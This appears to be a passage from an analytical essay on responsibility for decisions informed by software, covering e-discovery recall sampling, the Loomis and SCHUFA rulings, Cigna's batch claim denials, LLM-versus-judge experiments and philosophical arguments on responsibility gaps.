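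The Decoder attributes all the early cases to lawyers, but the list also includes people who represented themselves. Judges and opposing lawyers have probably become better at spotting fakes. Nobody knows how many filings used AI without incident, so the count can't show whether the tools are becoming more reliable or their users more careful.

### Documents that nobody reads through

In American civil cases, each side must hand over relevant documents that the other side requests. A large company may have millions of emails to search, and law firms used to hire teams of lawyers to read them. In *technology-assisted review*, software learns from a small part of the collection and does most of the sorting:

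1. The lawyers collect documents from the people likely to have relevant ones, and remove duplicates.
2. A lawyer who knows the case reads a sample and marks each document as relevant or not.
3. The software learns which words, senders and other features go with her marks, and ranks the remaining documents by how likely they are to be relevant.
4. The lawyers read the highest-ranked documents, and the software updates its ranking after each batch.
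5. Once new batches contain few relevant documents, the lawyers stop reading and discard the rest.
6. They read a random sample of the discards to estimate how much they have missed.

*Recall* is the share of all relevant documents that the search finds, and *precision* is the share of selected documents that are relevant.

In 2011 the lawyer Maura Grossman and the computer scientist Gordon Cormack published the study that did most to make this method respectable. They used results from a contest run by the US government's standards institute, in which teams searched emails from the energy company Enron for documents on five topics. Two teams that used technology-assisted review averaged 77 per cent recall and 85 per cent precision. Manual reviewers averaged 59 per cent recall and 32 per cent precision. The two teams had people read about 2 per cent of the documents on average.

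Grossman and Cormack chose two of the most successful teams, and Cormack had led one of them. The manual reviewers might also have done better with closer supervision. The paper's title claims only that technology-assisted review "can be" more effective than reading everything, which is about as much as the evidence supports. Still, the manual reviewers missed about two relevant documents in five, which undermined the assumption that reading every document is the safe method.

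American judges accepted the method a year later. In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), women who had worked for a public relations firm sued it for sex discrimination, and the firm had about three million emails to search. Both sides accepted in principle that the firm could use software, but they disagreed about how to make sure it worked. Under the plan that Judge Andrew Peck approved, the firm's lawyers would read a random sample of 2,399 emails, correct the software over seven rounds of at least 500 documents each, and then read another 2,399 from those the software had rejected. The firm also agreed to show the women's lawyers the documents it used to train the software, except those protected by legal privilege.

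The firm wanted to stop after the 40,000 highest-ranked documents, which it expected to cost $200,000 to review. Peck refused to set a cutoff before anyone had seen the results. He also repeated his earlier written comment that he might care less about the science inside a vendor's "black box" than about whether it found the relevant documents with high recall and precision. The Cures Act has almost the opposite emphasis, on letting doctors review the basis for a recommendation.

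### Measuring what the search missed

Suppose a company has a million documents. Its lawyers read the 100,000 that the software ranks highest, find 36,000 relevant ones and discard the other 900,000. They then read a random sample of 1,500 discarded documents and find that 15, or 1 per cent, are relevant. The 900,000 therefore probably include about 9,000 relevant documents.

| | Relevant | Not relevant | Total |
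|---|---|---|---|
| Read by the lawyers | 36,000 | 64,000 | 100,000 |
| Discarded (estimates) | 9,000 | 891,000 | 900,000 |
| Total | 45,000 | 955,000 | 1,000,000 |

Recall is therefore 36,000 out of 45,000, or 80 per cent. But another random sample might easily have contained 10 or 20 relevant documents. At the usual 95 per cent level of confidence, finding 15 in 1,500 is compatible with a true rate of 0.56 to 1.64 per cent, which means about 5,000 to 14,800 missed documents and recall of 71 to 88 per cent. If the lawyers had promised recall of at least 75 per cent, they couldn't prove from this sample that they had achieved it. A sample four times as large with the same share of relevant documents would narrow the range to 76 to 84 per cent.

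The calculation also depends on the lawyers recognising relevant documents when they read them. If they overlook one in four, both among the 100,000 and in the sample, then the collection really contains 60,000 relevant documents, and the 36,000 they hand over are only 60 per cent of them. The calculation still gives 80 per cent because it counts the overlooked documents in both groups as irrelevant. A firm can reduce this problem by having a senior lawyer mark the sample, mixed with documents the software selected so that she can't tell which ones it rejected.

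An overall figure can also hide poor performance on one kind of document. If 18,000 of the discards were in Korean, a sample of 1,500 would include only about 30 of them. Even if none of the 30 were relevant, there could still be 1,700 relevant documents in Korean. The lawyers would need a separate sample of the Korean discards to find out.

### What the lawyer answers for

Rule 11 does not apply to the exchange of documents. A lawyer instead signs under Rule 26(g), certifying that after a reasonable inquiry she believes the response complies with the rules. The plaintiffs in *Da Silva Moore* objected that no lawyer could certify a search done by software as complete. Judge Peck answered that Rule 26(g) doesn't require a lawyer to certify that a production of documents is complete.

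In the example, the lawyer answers for the decisions that produced the result, rather than for each of the 9,000 missed documents. Those decisions are whose emails she collected, who trained the software, when she stopped, how she drew the sample, and what she did when she saw the recall figure. If she never collected the chief executive's messages, high recall is no defence, because it describes only the documents she searched. If the sample had shown recall of 50 per cent and she had signed without looking further, she could hardly call her inquiry reasonable.

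The lawyer's signature therefore rests on performance authority, but she has better evidence for it than the radiologist had. The radiologist had only a record from other patients, while the lawyer tests the software on a random sample of the documents she is certifying. If the result is bad, she can also continue the search before anyone is harmed.

Courts accept a search that misses a fifth of the relevant documents but punish a lawyer for citing one invented case. The second error is much easier to avoid. A lawyer can find and remove fake citations in an afternoon, whereas reading a million documents would be very expensive and might miss more of the relevant ones. An invented case is also worthless to the court, while a search with 80 per cent recall still gives the other side 36,000 relevant documents.

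The remaining errors harm the other side, and that is a serious weakness. Recall counts every document equally, so the 9,000 missed documents could include the one email that would have decided the case. The opponent can challenge the method and ask for another search, but it can't object to the omission of an email it doesn't know exists. The parties have a better remedy for the opposite mistake, handing over a privileged document by accident, because a federal court can order in advance that the side which did so may still claim the privilege.

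English courts also allow the method. In *Pyrrho Investments v MWB Property* (2016), a judge approved it for about three million documents. The judges in *Ayinde* cited managing large disclosure exercises (disclosure is the English equivalent of discovery) as one useful application of AI in litigation.

Many lawyers now use language models for the sorting. A lawyer writes instructions that describe the case and what counts as relevant, much as she would for a junior colleague, instead of training the software on marked examples. The model reads each document, classifies it and gives a short reason. She tests the instructions on a few hundred documents and rewrites any that the model misapplies.

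The sampling check works as before, because it compares the model's answers with a lawyer's reading and doesn't depend on how the model reached them. But she needs a fresh sample, because she has adjusted her instructions to suit the documents she practised on, and the model will probably do better on those than on the rest. She should also make sure the vendor doesn't change the model halfway through, or her figure may apply to a version that sorted only some of the documents.

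### Advice without an answer key

Lawyers can measure how well software reviews documents by reading a sample and deciding whether each document is relevant. They can check some legal advice in a similar way. A firm could test whether software finds the right filing deadline, identifies a clause in a contract or flags a case that a higher court has overruled.

Predictions of who will win are harder. Suppose a client is suing for $400,000, and the defendant offers $200,000 to settle. If she refuses, she will spend another $50,000 on the case whether she wins or loses. If *p* is her chance of winning, going to trial is worth $400,000 × *p* − $50,000 on average, which is more than the offer only if *p* is above 62.5 per cent. A software estimate of 70 per cent would therefore favour refusing the offer. But if the true figure is 60 per cent, she should accept, unless she has other reasons to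 want a trial.

A firm would need about 80 comparable cases in which the software had forecast a 70 per cent chance and a court had then decided, to find out whether such forecasts are accurate to within 10 points either way. Few firms will have them, since most civil cases end without a trial, and when a client accepts a settlement offer, nobody learns what the court would have decided. The cases that do reach judgment are also unusual, often because both sides thought they could win.

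The US Supreme Court is an exception, because it publishes the outcome of every case it decides. Daniel Katz, Michael Bommarito and Josh Blackman reported in 2017 that their model correctly predicted about 70 per cent of the Court's outcomes over nearly two centuries, using only information available before each decision. Over the past century, the model was only about 5 percentage points more accurate than a well-chosen simple guessing rule. Even a much better record on the Supreme Court would be little evidence of how well a model could predict a contract dispute in a county court.

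Competent lawyers may disagree on questions such as whether a client should sign a contract or which argument will persuade a judge, and no later event settles who was right. A firm could ask leading specialists to grade the software's advice without telling them where it came from. This could show that the software agrees with the specialists more often than an ordinary lawyer does, but not that its judgment is better than theirs, because their opinions would be the standard for grading it.

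The American Bar Association's committee is therefore stricter here than it is about summaries of contracts. It says lawyers may not rely on AI alone to advise clients or negotiate their claims. It also wants a lawyer to tell her client when AI will influence an important decision, such as an assessment of the case's likely outcome, because the client would want to know whether the lawyer is using her own judgment or deferring to the software. Disclosure lets the client ask for the lawyer's own reasons, but it doesn't make the forecast more reliable. A lawyer who adopts a forecast because the software is "usually right" is relying on a track record that nobody has measured in most areas of law.

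## A sentence, a credit score and insurance denials

A client who distrusts a lawyer's forecast can hire another lawyer, but a defendant can't choose another judge, and people who are denied a loan or an insurance payment seldom meet whoever turned them down. They depend on the law to determine whether a person made the decision or merely signed what software had produced. The highest courts of Wisconsin and the European Union have approached this question very differently, and an American health insurer has shown how little review can precede a signature.

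### A secret score at a sentencing hearing

Prosecutors believed that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The judge received a report on him that included scores from COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending. According to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), COMPAS uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to rate his risk before trial, his general risk of reoffending and his risk of violence, each from one to ten. Loomis scored high on all three.

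The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record under supervision and "the risk assessment tools that have been utilized". Loomis got six years in prison and five under supervision. Yet corrections officials had written in the report that the scores were not meant to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is.

Neither Loomis nor the judge could find out how COMPAS had calculated the scores, because its maker, Northpointe, treats the weighting as a trade secret. An expert witness testified that the judge didn't know whether the program had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. Loomis's lawyer, Rosenberg (2016), argued that this secrecy kept defendants from challenging the score's scientific validity.

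The Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that Loomis had seen the same scores as the judge and could check the 21 questions and answers attached to them, such as how often the police had arrested him (12 times). He could also point to other facts that made the scores look wrong. These checks are real but limited. Loomis could confirm the 12 arrests, but unlike the doctor with the asthma alert, he couldn't look up the rule for scoring them, so he didn't know whether they had added half a point to his score or four.

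The court also restricted what judges may do with COMPAS. They may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and it may not be the determining factor in whether he can live safely in the community under supervision. They must name other factors that independently support the sentence. And any report that contains a score must warn the judge that:

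- Northpointe has kept the weighting secret;
- the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals;
- some studies have questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately rates members of minorities as high-risk;
- nobody had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population, and such tools need constant monitoring as populations change;
- its developers intended it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

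### Why the warnings may not help

An unsigned comment in the *Harvard Law Review* (2017) doubted that these warnings would make judges sceptical in any useful way. The warnings tell a judge that people have criticised COMPAS, but not how strong the criticisms are, and most judges have no way to find out.

The warning about minorities shows how serious this is. The investigative newsroom ProPublica had found that, among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who did not go on to reoffend, COMPAS had rated about 45 per cent of the black defendants as higher-risk, compared with 23 per cent of the white ones. Northpointe replied that black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate. Both findings can be true if the two groups reoffend at different rates overall. If a judge lowers a black defendant's high score to allow for the first finding, she makes it a worse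 prediction according to the second. The warning alerts her to a problem but gives no guidance on whether to adjust the score, or in which direction.

She would learn more from the program's record, but in 2016 that record was mediocre. In a California validation study, the general scale got 0.70 on a standard measure, the probability that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who didn't. A coin toss would get 0.5. Another study, which Justice Shirley Abrahamson cited in a separate opinion, found that a model using only sex, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests did as well as COMPAS. Nobody had shown that COMPAS predicted better than judges, so the case for its performance authority was weak.

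Abrahamson agreed with the result but admitted that her court didn't understand COMPAS. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it worked and got few answers. Northpointe had offered to submit a brief, but the court refused it without giving a reason, even though, she wrote, "the court needed all the help it could get."

The case depended on the trial judge's account of his own reasoning. At a later hearing he said that COMPAS had only reinforced his view, and that without it the sentence "would have been exactly the same". The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted this and concluded that he had given the scores little or no weight. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack added that judges may *consider* COMPAS but not *rely* on it.

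That distinction is hard to apply. A judge has no reason to consider a score that could never change a sentence, and if the score tips a close case, the judge has relied on it. Nobody can test the trial judge's claim either, since he sentenced Loomis only once. The score was also poor independent reinforcement for his conclusion. By Northpointe's own account, COMPAS scores depend largely on criminal history, which the judge had already considered, so a high score partly reflected the same arrests.

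### When a credit score is a decision

A German woman whom the court papers call OQ also wanted to know how a secret scoring method worked. A lender had turned her down after SCHUFA, a credit agency, gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but it cited trade secrecy and refused to disclose which facts it used and how it weighted them. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

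The argument mattered because Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly agreed. Where the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can at least give her side, contest the outcome and have a human intervene.

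In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, a bank could escape Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the score implied. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan in almost all cases. Such scoring is therefore unlawful unless an exception applies, and the judges left it to the German court to decide whether German law provided one.

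They also worried about a gap much like the one between HeartWise and its clinic. If SCHUFA was right, only the lender would owe OQ an explanation, and it wouldn't have the information to give one because SCHUFA held it.

The judgment doesn't define "strongly", a practical problem that a commentary on Mondaq, a website for legal articles, discusses. A bank could point out that its staff read every application. Counting how often they follow the score wouldn't show how much they rely on it, because careful people also agree most of the time with a score that is usually right. A better test is to compare applicants just above and just below the cutoff. Suppose the bank refuses 95 per cent of people who score 49 and 10 per cent of those who score 50. People one point apart hardly differ in their debts or income, so the score must be determining most of these refusals, whatever reasons the loan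 officers write in the file.

### Explanations, and changes to Article 22

The court dealt with secrecy more directly in 2025, after a mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract. The credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her automatically, but the information it gave her suggested that her credit was very good. She was entitled to an explanation that would let her understand and challenge the decision, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's summary of the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

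The agency has to explain, briefly and in plain terms, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a description of every step wouldn't meet this requirement. It might be enough to tell her how much different data would have changed the result. If the agency claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much she may see. In Wisconsin, by contrast, even the judges couldn't see the weighting because it was secret.

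This kind of explanation is useful for exposing wrong inputs. If the agency tells the customer that she would have passed with a higher income, she can check whether it had her income right. But she can't tell whether people with her income really fail to pay their phone bills. To check the score's record on that, she needs somebody with access to many customers' results.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 by rewording it as a list of cases in which automated decisions are allowed. Under the new wording, a company could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision instead. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must still approve the proposal, which is separate from the AI Act amendment of July 2026. The proposal does not seem to affect the ruling that a score can be a decision.

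Britain went further in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced the British version of Article 22. Companies may now make most significant decisions automatically as long as people can contest them and get a human to intervene, though tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. The Act treats a decision as automated if it involved no "meaningful human involvement", so having someone sign off on a decision without considering it doesn't exempt it from the rules.

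### A hundred hours for 300,000 denials

Loomis and OQ could not check their scores because the scoring methods were secret. Doctors at Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, could have checked the claims they refused but spent almost no time on them.

In many states a company doctor has to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described how Cigna met this requirement. Its PXDX ("procedure-to-diagnosis") list set out the tests and treatments it accepted for each illness. Software compared claims with the list and sent mismatches to a doctor, who signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to sign 50. Internal records showed over 300,000 refusals in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or 100 hours of doctors' time. At five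 minutes per claim, reviewing them would have occupied more than 70 doctors full time for those two months.

In one case, Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test for Nick van Terheyden, himself a doctor, telling him it was not medically necessary. The test had confirmed that he had a vitamin D deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test.

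Nobody has shown that PXDX judged claims better than doctors would have. It was a list Cigna had drawn up, and ProPublica found no measured error rate for it. A doctor could have followed its logic easily, so the argument for deferring to the more accurate screening software does not support Cigna.

The cost of reviewing claims helps explain the system. Former executives said that refusing a claim after a proper review could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had paid many small claims instead. In 2014 it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list, and estimated that this would produce 17,800 more refusals a year and save about $2.4 million. That is roughly $135 per refusal, less than a proper review would have cost. Requiring a doctor to look at each claim had therefore protected patients partly by making small refusals unprofitable. Patients lost that protection when doctors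 began signing refusals in batches, although every refusal still had a doctor's name on it.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built the system to pay for certain routine screenings faster. It also said the reviews denied nobody care because they took place after treatment, which is a fair point, but patients whose claims are rejected still get the bill. Cigna said it was "incorrect" that PXDX let doctors reject claims without examining them, but it wouldn't give details. In ProPublica's follow-up report, Cigna added that it had passed any savings on to its clients and that not all claims went through PXDX, which the original article had already made clear.

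Patients could appeal, but Cigna expected only 5 per cent of them to do so. At that rate, no doctor would examine 285,000 of 300,000 refused claims. A congressional committee noted that patients in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, the private version of the public insurance for older people, appealed about a fifth of refusals to authorise treatment in advance and won about 80 per cent of those appeals. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the share of all refusals that were wrong may be much lower. Cigna could have estimated that share by having doctors properly review a random sample of refusals, as lawyers do with discarded emails.

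### The lawsuits and California's law

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, and in March 2025 a federal judge let some of them proceed with claims that Cigna had breached its duties to them and competed unfairly. According to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025), he relied on Cigna's own requirement that a human doctor evaluate the need for care. He dismissed the claims for the benefits themselves, though Bloomberg Law's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that he allowed the patients to try again. They could therefore pursue their complaint that nobody had reviewed their insurance claims, even though they had not yet adequately alleged that Cigna should have paid them.

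Cigna (2025) denied in its formal answer that PXDX is an "algorithm". The label has little bearing on whether a doctor reviewed anything. In August 2026 the two sides were still exchanging evidence, and the *Joint Stipulation* (2026) records that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, some after technology-assisted review. That month, the *Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas* (2026) removed one of the three patients still named in the case.

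The families of two dead patients brought a similar case against UnitedHealth in Minnesota. They say the company overrode doctors and cut off payment using nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. In Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, a spokesperson for UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum said the tool only helps inform families and carers about what a patient may need and does not decide coverage. In 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims but let those based on the contract proceed, because the insurance documents told members that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions.

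In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over a wide range of documents (Becker's, *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*). In August the two sides were still arguing about whether the company could add a new defence so late (*Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026). Neither court had yet ruled on whether doctors or software had really made the decisions.

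California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, forbids software to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed doctor or another qualified professional may do that, after considering the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's medical history and the individual circumstances. The law covers reviews both before and after treatment, and regulators may inspect the software. Insurers can still approve claims automatically, which seems sensible because paying too readily seldom harms a patient.

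The law sets no minimum time for a review. It also can't protect many people who get insurance through work, because federal law largely exempts employers that pay directly for their staff's care from state insurance rules.

### What would show that a person decided

| | What matters | Best evidence | How an empty sign-off could still pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Loomis* | The reasons the judge gives | Transcript of the hearing | The judge lists other reasons after seeing the score |
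| SCHUFA | What in fact settles the outcome | Pattern across many decisions | Staff overrule the score now and then at random |
| SB 1120 | What the doctor considered | Files opened and time spent | The doctor opens each file without reading it |

A Cigna doctor could have satisfied the *Loomis* test with a standard paragraph in every letter, saying that she had considered the claim and that the software only confirmed her view. She would fail the SCHUFA test if a mismatch on the list nearly always led to a refusal, and she would fail California's test because nobody can consider a medical history in 1.2 seconds. Time records are useful here because they can show that a review was too short for anyone to have read the file, though a long review isn't proof of reading.

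The SCHUFA test is the hardest to satisfy with words alone, but it requires many similar decisions. A single criminal sentence can't show whether COMPAS determined it, so a court system would have to compare many defendants on either side of a cutoff, as with the bank's applicants. (The GDPR doesn't govern criminal sentencing even in Europe, where a separate directive applies.) An insurer could test its reviewers more directly by adding some plainly wrong refusals to the queue and counting how many they catch, much as researchers gave radiologists wrong suggestions to measure automation bias.

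### Language models compared with judges

The *Loomis* test also assumes that judges know what influenced them and report it. A 2016 experiment by Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn makes this doubtful. They gave about 30 American federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal from a war crimes tribunal. They varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether an earlier case supported the conviction. The share of judges who upheld the conviction differed by 45 percentage points between the two defendants, while the precedent had no detectable effect. Yet the judges' written reasons discussed precedent and policy and never mentioned the defendant's character. The sample was small, so the true difference could be much smaller, but a transcript of a judge's reasons is weak evidence of what influenced the decision.

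For *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave the same case to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Unlike the judges, the model followed the precedent and ignored the sympathetic details, and the researchers couldn't change this by rewording their instructions. Their 2026 follow-up used a car accident case that 61 federal judges had also decided, in which the main question was which state's law applied. GPT-5 always gave the answer the researchers counted as legally correct, while the judges gave it about half the time.

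This is striking, but running one model many times on one case is closer to asking a single judge repeatedly than to testing many judges. The scoring also assumes that the case has a correct answer. Some of the judges were applying a flexible standard, so what the researchers counted as a mistake may have been a defensible use of discretion. Ignoring the defendant's character was right in the war crimes appeal, where it was legally irrelevant, but judges are legally required to consider character at sentencing.

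Would consistency at least give a machine authority to sentence? Defendants have good reason to want it, because a sentence shouldn't depend on which judge is free that morning. But consistency is only half of accuracy. Statisticians split the average squared error of a set of judgments into two parts:

average squared error = bias² + spread²

Bias is how far the average judgment is from the right one, and spread is how much judgments vary around their average. Suppose the right sentence for a certain burglary is 24 months. Judges average 24 months with a spread of 6, and a machine always gives 30. If error is bias squared plus spread squared, the judges' error is 0 + 36 and the machine's is 36 + 0, so the machine is perfectly consistent but no more accurate. It gives every such burglar 6 extra months, though a legislature could correct this for all of them at once if anyone knew that 24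 was right.

Nobody knows whether a machine would choose real sentences better than judges do. Judges punish people to deter crime, to rehabilitate offenders, to protect the public, and because the offender deserves it. As with much legal advice, there is no agreed correct answer to check a machine's choice against. A machine that matched the average judge would also reproduce any bias that judge had against a group.

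Bail is more promising because part of the decision has a measurable outcome. Jon Kleinberg and co-authors estimated in 2018 that an algorithm trained on New York City cases could have cut missed court appearances by up to 25 per cent without jailing more people, or jailed up to 42 per cent fewer people without increasing missed appearances. They had to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released, so the real gains might be smaller. A careful trial could measure those gains, and an algorithm that passed would have performance authority on whether a defendant will return to court.

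A machine could also predict reoffending better than a sentencing judge does. The judge would then have good reason to accept its estimate over her own, if its record of accurate predictions covered defendants like the one in front of her. She would still have to decide how many months in prison a given risk justifies, because accurate predictions don't determine that.

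## Whether someone can be responsible for a judgment they could not check

A judge who accepts a machine's estimate of the risk still has to choose the sentence, and she can be asked to answer for that choice. The screening radiologist made much less of the decision herself. She signed for a recall because the software had a better record than she did, and if the recall was a mistake, it is hard to say what she did wrong. Philosophers have argued for over twenty years about whether anyone is responsible in such cases, partly because they mean different things by "responsible".

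An invented case makes their answers easier to compare. A hospital installs software that looks for sepsis and requires its doctors to act on every alert within an hour. The software flags a man who had a hip operation two days earlier. He has a slight fever and a fast pulse, which could come from sepsis or from the operation. Blood cultures take a day or more, and if he has sepsis, waiting for them could kill him. The doctor examines him, finds nothing decisive and signs an order for an antibiotic. The drug causes a severe allergic reaction that nobody could have predicted, and he suffers brain damage. The cultures grow nothing, and his doctors conclude that he never had sepsis.

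### The sceptical argument

A sceptic about signatures can argue as follows:

1. A person deserves blame for a harmful judgment only if she could have known that it was wrong and could have acted on that knowledge.
2. A signer who can't check a machine's judgment could not have known that it was wrong. She had the formal power to reject it, but no way of telling when to use that power.
3. So she doesn't deserve blame when the judgment is wrong.
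4. People blame her anyway, because her signature made the judgment hers.
5. Her signature therefore attracts blame that she doesn't deserve.

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argues from the premise that responsibility requires knowledge and control. The manual for an ordinary machine describes what the machine will do, so the operator accepts responsibility for the results by switching it on. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. But nobody can write such a manual for a machine that learns its own rules from examples. Neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do in a particular case, so Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to hold either of them responsible. He calls this a *responsibility gap*.

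Matthias gives the example of a program that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas with no senior pathologist. He considers having an expert verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but rejects the idea because a clinic with an expert wouldn't need the program. That objection is weaker now that hospitals use such programs alongside experts. But Matthias also thinks that a person can't supervise a machine that has better information than she does, and this applies to the doctor with the sepsis alert even though she is at the bedside.

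Matthias's conclusion is too broad because he deliberately treats moral and legal responsibility together. A doctor who lacked knowledge and control has a good excuse against blame, but she may still have a duty to explain what she did, and someone may still owe the patient money. Matthias himself points out that when an accident is nobody's fault, society often shares the cost through taxes and insurance.

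### Why the blame lands on the nearest person

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) gives evidence that people blame operators who had little control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that in an automated system, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

Elish's main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away from the reactor. The operators had no direct reading of an important water level and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. The plant's managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the trouble, but had chosen not to shut down the reactor. Less than two weeks after the accident, a front-page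 headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed it primarily on human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but they were acting on misleading information from instruments that other people had designed.

Certification can also shift blame to the human operator. An aircraft's autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over in an emergency, even though research shows that people are bad at taking over suddenly. When Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, killing 228 people, the autopilot had met that standard, so under the certification rules only the pilots could have failed.

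The blame can also lead to punishment. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The software failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking. Within days the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault but that the safety driver might face charges. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and prosecutors never charged the company. She is a less sympathetic example than the plant operators because she was looking down shortly before the crash.

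Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and newspapers blamed the computer. The technicians couldn't have known anything was wrong, and investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer before the public heard about it. The doctor with the sepsis alert has a weaker defense against blame than those technicians, because she examined the patient and could have refused to sign.

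Elish's evidence comes from a few accidents and concerns public perceptions, not legal liability. But it fits the surveys in which people held doctors more liable than software makers or hospitals.

### When a signature makes bad software acceptable

The signature may also do harm before anything goes wrong. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 laws, guidance documents and similar policies that require or recommend human oversight. These policies assume that people can catch an algorithm's mistakes, but most of the research Green reviews contradicts this. Police officers in London, for instance, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. When American judges overrule risk scores, they often do so to jail defendants whose scores favored release.

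Green thinks that promising human oversight reassures people about software they should reject, and lets an organisation claim credit for the software while avoiding criticism of it. Austria's public employment service praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm that helped decide what support to give job seekers. When people raised concerns, the service described the algorithm as merely a "second opinion" that staff had to review. Similarly, a hospital could advertise that its sepsis software finds patients doctors miss, then point out after a mistake that a doctor made the decision.

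Some regulators suspect that a person who almost always agrees with an algorithm isn't really deciding. Green replies that encouraging more disagreement makes things worse if people disagree in the wrong cases. He would instead require a government agency to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed human review works, and to get public approval before using it. He says officials who don't trust an algorithm without frequent overrides should improve it or stop using it.

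This last demand seems too strict. A hospital might reasonably use software that fails whenever a sensor slips off a patient's finger, as long as nurses reliably notice the slipped sensor. But Green's demand for evidence would handle that case well, because the hospital could test whether the nurses notice.

### Laboratories and consultants

Doctors relied on judgments they couldn't check long before they had software. A physician doesn't repeat the chemistry behind a blood test, and a family doctor can't check a neurologist's judgment on most questions. If such reliance is compatible with responsibility, the sceptic has to explain why software is different.

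Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, uses as a model the American law on professionals who rely on a consultant's advice. The professional has a duty to "cross-examine" the advice. She must use her own judgment, notice obviously wrong recommendations, and ask for clarification when the advice is ambiguous or outside the consultant's field. If she follows a clearly unreasonable recommendation without checking it, she is at least partly liable. But she can only question what she has been told. If the consultant hides important assumptions or presents a guess as a fact, liability shifts back to him for negligent misrepresentation.

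Yao would treat software developers in the same way. In the *Mata* case, a court could ask whether ChatGPT's interface presented the invented cases as real ones it had found or labelled them as unverified. The developer might be liable if the interface hid the uncertainty, but lawyers who ignored a clear warning would bear most of the responsibility. Yao's proposal is not settled law, and the misrepresentation rule it cites was written for financial losses, so an injured patient would probably need a related rule that covers physical harm.

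Suppose the doctor had telephoned a specialist in infections. She could have asked why he suspected sepsis and whether the operation might explain the fever. He could have asked how the patient looked and changed his mind based on her answer. The software gives her a score and perhaps a list of the measurements that raised it. She can confirm that the measurements belong to this patient and see whether the patient looks ill. But she can't find out how information the software was never given would affect the score.

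Doctors rely on blood analysers every day, although an analyser doesn't answer questions. The ability to answer questions therefore can't be the whole difference. Neither can Yao's point that AI systems only imitate a partner with commitments and shared knowledge, since an analyser doesn't even imitate one.

Relying on the analyser is acceptable because people are responsible for it. A laboratory director answers for its calibration and quality checks, its tests have known margins of error, and doctors are trained to interpret the results. A consultant answers for his own advice, and a patient can sue him if he gives it carelessly. When the doctor defers to the analyser or the consultant, somebody else has to explain a mistake, but there may be no such person when she defers to the sepsis software.

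The comparison with consultants doesn't refute the sceptic in many hospitals today, but it suggests a remedy that requires no change in the software. The hospital could appoint someone to answer for the alert as a laboratory director answers for a blood test, with the authority to test the alert and switch it off. The doctor would then be responsible for the questions she could ask, such as whether the readings were right, and the director would be responsible for the rest.

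### Answering for the decision to rely

Another reply is that the doctor is responsible for relying on the software, even though she can't answer for its judgment. Similarly, lawyers doing document review certify how they ran a search, not that the software classified every email correctly.

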